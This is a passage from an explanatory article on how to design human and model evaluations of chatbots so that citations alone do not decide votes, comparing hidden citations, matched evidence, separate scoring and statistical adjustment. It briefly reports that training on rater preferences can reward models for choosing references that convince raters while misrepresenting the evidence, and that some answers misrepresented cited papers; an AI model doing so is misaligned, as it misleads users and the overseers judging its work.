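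Zouhar and colleagues asked translators for the largest number of translations they could judge at once. Two translators said two, three said three and one said four. The passages were 10 to 120 words long, with at most four per document. Many chatbot answers are longer, and a rater who wants to check a quotation must read the quoted source too. Song and colleagues found that people comparing two translations side by side agreed most on the shortest passages. A set of three that suits a professional translator working on a paragraph could therefore be too much for a rater reading three long answers and their sources.

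## Other ways to keep citations from deciding the vote

Showing raters a third answer gives them more to read, and unless it makes them more careful, citing everything still helps a chatbot just as much. Other designs deal with citations more directly and need to show only one or two answers.

### Hiding the citations

Researchers can remove the citations from every answer before raters see it. This keeps raters from favoring or rejecting an answer by default because it has citations.

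OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, collected quotations and wrote answers based on them. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared its answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions, which typically had no citations. The researchers stripped the citations and references from WebGPT's answers and hired new raters who hadn't seen the detailed instructions they usually gave raters. The new raters judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall. They preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time, with ties counting as half.

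The drawback is that raters have to check the facts themselves. The instructions asked them to look up any claim that wasn't obvious, but Nakano and colleagues point out that this often takes expertise even with a search engine. A hurried rater may skip the search and judge by how confident the answer sounds. In the spacewalk example, the quotation about Gagarin at least gave a careful rater a way to spot the error.

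Hiding citations also doesn't make the answers look alike. WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit users', and some Reddit answers contained links. Raters were told not to open the links, which may have counted against those answers. When Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations in answers from Gemini with search, voters leaned towards Gemini without search for tasks such as editing text, though the difference could be due to chance. The answers without search often used more lists and headings.

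A milder option is to show all citations in the same format. In an early analysis of about 7,000 votes, Miroyan and colleagues compared a standard citation format with each company's own. The standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, which would raise a 50% win rate to 51%, and the leaderboard barely changed. A common format helps keep models anonymous, but one answer can still have citations when the other has none.

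### Giving both answers evidence, or neither

Researchers can also leave citations visible and compare only answers that all have them or all lack them. Raters then can't choose an answer just because it has citations, but they can still judge the quality of the citations.

Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's answers with answers people wrote using the same browsing tool. Both came with references, and raters preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. They consider this result more meaningful than the Reddit one because raters could check both answers and the styles were similar. The gap between this 56% and the 69% in the Reddit comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiding citations, since the opponents, raters and instructions also differed.

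DeepMind matched evidence when comparing Sparrow with GopherCite, and SciArena goes further by giving both models the same passages. Even in SciArena, one answer can have more citations than the other, so matching answers on whether they have citations doesn't remove every visible difference.

Researchers can get matched pairs by making every model search, but then they are testing behavior users may never see. They can also keep only the pairs in which both models happened to cite a source. This distorts the sample if a model cites only when its search goes well, because the remaining pairs leave out that model's poor searches.

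### Scoring each answer before choosing

*Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere had people compare its model with competitors. Annotators saw two answers, scored each separately from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and could label common faults. They then chose between the answers on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. Cohere shuffled the order of the answers and used about 65 annotators for each set of 800 prompts.

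Cohere counted ties as half a win and ignored the difference between strong and slight preferences when calculating win rates. Using the full scale didn't change the models' ranking, but Cohere found that offering it made annotators more confident in their ratings.

Scoring first should discourage default choices, because the rater has to form some opinion of both answers before picking one. But a rater can still give the cited answer a four and the other a three just because of the citation, and Cohere doesn't compare this method with a plain vote.

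Researchers can detect such choices more easily by asking separate questions about support and overall quality. If a rater says that a quotation doesn't support an answer but picks that answer anyway, researchers can look for another reason, such as clearer writing. Sparrow's raters answered questions of this kind.

Nakano and colleagues designed a more thorough procedure for WebGPT's training data. Raters read an answer, judged how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well each claim was supported. They repeated this for the other answer, compared the two on points such as coherence and unsupported claims, and gave an overall preference. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Without the exception for common knowledge, an uncited answer to an easy question would fail automatically.

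Comparisons took about ten minutes on average, and raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required raters to complete every step in only a tenth of comparisons. In the rest, everything except the final preference was optional. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the extra judgements, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

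Judging whether a claim is supported by its references is easier than judging whether it is true. But Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

It is unclear how much separate questions improve people's judgements. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Evaluating each quality separately significantly improved language models' judgements, especially on accuracy, but not those of crowd workers. The RankME study found that workers agreed much more when they judged each quality in a separate task, although agreement does not show that their judgements were correct.

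### Scoring answers without comparing them

With absolute ratings alone, the rater never sees two answers together, so neither can win just by being the only one with a citation.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether scoring answers separately makes language models better judges. They recorded which of two answers each of four judge models from the Llama and Qwen families preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, sophisticated or flattering without changing the facts. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each separately.

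This may be partly because separate scores are less sensitive to any difference between answers, good or bad. When Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of equally good answers, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in 2% to 7%.

A further test suggests that an assertive tone also affected separate scores less than direct comparisons. The judges had to identify which answer followed three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. Direct comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer sounded more assertive, especially if it broke only one or two of the instructions. Separate scores stayed about as accurate.

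Scoring each answer separately also keeps other answers from affecting the result. In another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, replacing the third answer in a set reversed a Llama model's preference between the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

These results are weak evidence about people and citations, because the judges were all language models and none of the changes added a citation. Smith and colleagues did find that human judges favored longer chatbot answers more when comparing answers side by side than when rating them one at a time. But in experiments by Ding and colleagues and by Li and Aral, even random or invented citations increased people's trust in single answers. Rating answers one at a time therefore doesn't remove the influence of citations on people, and no study seems to have measured whether it reduces that influence.

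People also give overall scores inconsistently, so asking them about one answer at a time is more promising when the question has a fairly clear meaning, such as whether a quotation supports a claim.

### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Analysts can leave the rating screen as it is and correct the votes statistically. They add differences between the answers, such as length or number of citations, to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Miroyan and colleagues did to measure the effect of citations. They then rank the models by the strengths estimated after accounting for those differences. This takes little effort and works on votes that people have already cast.

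*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes the method for length and formatting. It divides the difference between the two answers' counts by the sum of those counts, so 20 extra words matter more between short answers than between long ones. On this scale, one citation against none is as big a difference as ten against none, while eight against five is less than a quarter as big. The scale therefore suits the worry about evidence being present or absent.

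The adjustment can change a leaderboard considerably. In the analysis by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of its time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted their early votes for the number of citations, more models shared a rank. One Perplexity model cited two to three times as many sources as Google's, so the adjustment affected some companies' models more than others. When they also adjusted for answer length and types of source, the top six models all lost points and the rest hardly changed.

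The points a model loses in this adjustment may have been deserved. Suppose model A searches more thoroughly than model B, which gives it better information and a one-unit lead in citations. A wins 60% of their comparisons, so its log-odds of winning are 0.41. Subtracting the citation coefficient of 0.21 leaves 0.20, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. The adjustment halves A's margin above 50%, even though voters may have been rewarding only the better information.

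Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the same problem for length, since step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects. Arena gives a similar warning about its adjustment for positive tone.

Measuring more of the answer's content helps somewhat. Hou and colleagues included in their analysis how much material each answer had that the other lacked, and found that an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 4.2-point higher chance of winning. Their adjusted ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 with SciArena's own, so the adjustment changed the ranking only modestly. This measure doesn't capture accuracy, because the additional material can be wrong. Miroyan and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and support separately and comparing them with the votes.

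### Ties and written reasons

A tie button helps raters who can't separate two answers and would otherwise pick the one with citations. It doesn't change the votes of raters who always pick the answer with citations, because they never feel undecided. Some people also avoid tie buttons, like the consumers who said they preferred one of two identical potato chips.

Ties matter most when the texts are nearly the same. For each of 100 news articles, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed raters five pairs of summaries from the same two models and let them say they had no preference. Raters picked the same model only 46% of the time, so the winner often depended on which summaries they saw.

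Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to prompts on which two models are easy to tell apart. They generate several answers from each model and calculate:

$$\text{separability} = \max(\text{similarity within A},\ \text{similarity within B}) - \text{similarity between A and B}$$

If A's answers have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other, B's have 0.7, and answers from different models have 0.6, the separability is 0.3. Analysts could use separability to check for default choices if they measure similarity with the citations removed. If cited answers win mainly on prompts with low separability, raters are probably using citations to break ties.

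A "both are bad" button addresses a different problem, that a useless answer can win because of a citation. SciArena's voters used it in about 3% of their first 20,832 votes and called a tie in 8%. Zhao and colleagues then examined a sample of the answers voters had called bad, along with upsets in which a top model lost. One common fault was misrepresenting the cited papers.

SciArena also lets voters explain their choice in writing. Researchers can then see what voters say they value, but this could encourage default choices, because "it gives a source" is an easy reason to write. Asking raters to copy the part of the quotation that supports the answer would probably work better, since they would have to read the quotation.

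### A chatbot that decides when to cite

These designs are hardest to apply to a chatbot that, like Sparrow, decides when to cite. Suppose that one chatbot cites sources for 60 factual questions but not in 40 exchanges of small talk, and that a rival cites sources every time. Because their texts are equally good, careful raters split evenly on the factual questions, but in small talk 80% of them prefer the answer without a citation.

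If every rater is careful, the selective chatbot wins half of the 60 factual comparisons and 32 of the 40 small-talk comparisons, for a total of 62%. Now suppose that 30% of raters pick evidence by default. On factual questions both answers include evidence, so these raters also split evenly. In small talk they all pick the other chatbot, so the selective chatbot gets only 80% of the remaining 70% of votes, or 56%.

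| Design | Selective chatbot's share of votes |
|---|---|
| Citations shown, all raters careful | 62% |
| Citations shown, 30% choose evidence by default | 52% |
| Citations shown, 50% choose evidence by default | 46% |
| Citations hidden | 50% |
| Only pairs in which both answers cite | 50% |
| Citations shown, votes adjusted for citations | 50% |

Hiding the citations makes the chatbots look equal, although one makes better decisions about when to cite. Matching has the same effect because it discards all the small talk. Adjusting the votes does too, because the selective chatbot's only advantage is leaving out unwanted citations, and the formula attributes that advantage to the citation term. Showing the citations preserves the difference, but default choices shrink it and can reverse it.

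Researchers can avoid this by asking raters whether an answer needs evidence before showing them any, as in the Sparrow evaluation. By this measure, the selective chatbot in the example would be right 100 times out of 100 and its rival 60 times. But raters may change their minds once they see an answer, as Sparrow's raters sometimes did.

Language models may be poor substitutes for people on this question. In Ando and Harada's study, people picked sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed" 59% of the time. Nearly all the models tested did so substantially more often, two of them by more than a quarter. A developer who relied on these models would probably teach a chatbot to cite too much.

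Another approach is to hide the sources and then restore them. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) describes such a test on AI agents choosing from lists of search results. The agents saw the same lists with source names and links hidden, then with the links restored, and finally with both names and links. Restoring them widened the gap between favoured and disfavoured sources. In nine of the eleven models, the links alone accounted for over 80% of the increase.

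Human voters could be split into two groups, one seeing only the text and the other seeing the same answers with their citations. In the small-talk example with 30% default choices, the selective chatbot's share would rise from 50% in the first group to 56% in the second, showing that the rival lost votes because of its citations. Separating considered preferences from default choices would still require irrelevant quotations, as in the spacewalk test.

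The best design therefore depends on what the researchers want to know:

| Question | Suitable design | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text better? | Hide all citations and allow ties | Raters must check facts themselves |
| Is the evidence sound? | Ask whether each source supports its claim | Slow, and a supported claim can still be false |
| Was it right to cite? | Ask whether evidence is needed before showing answers | Raters may change their minds after reading |
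| Which product do users prefer? | Show answers as users would see them, and allow ties | Default choices count as preferences |
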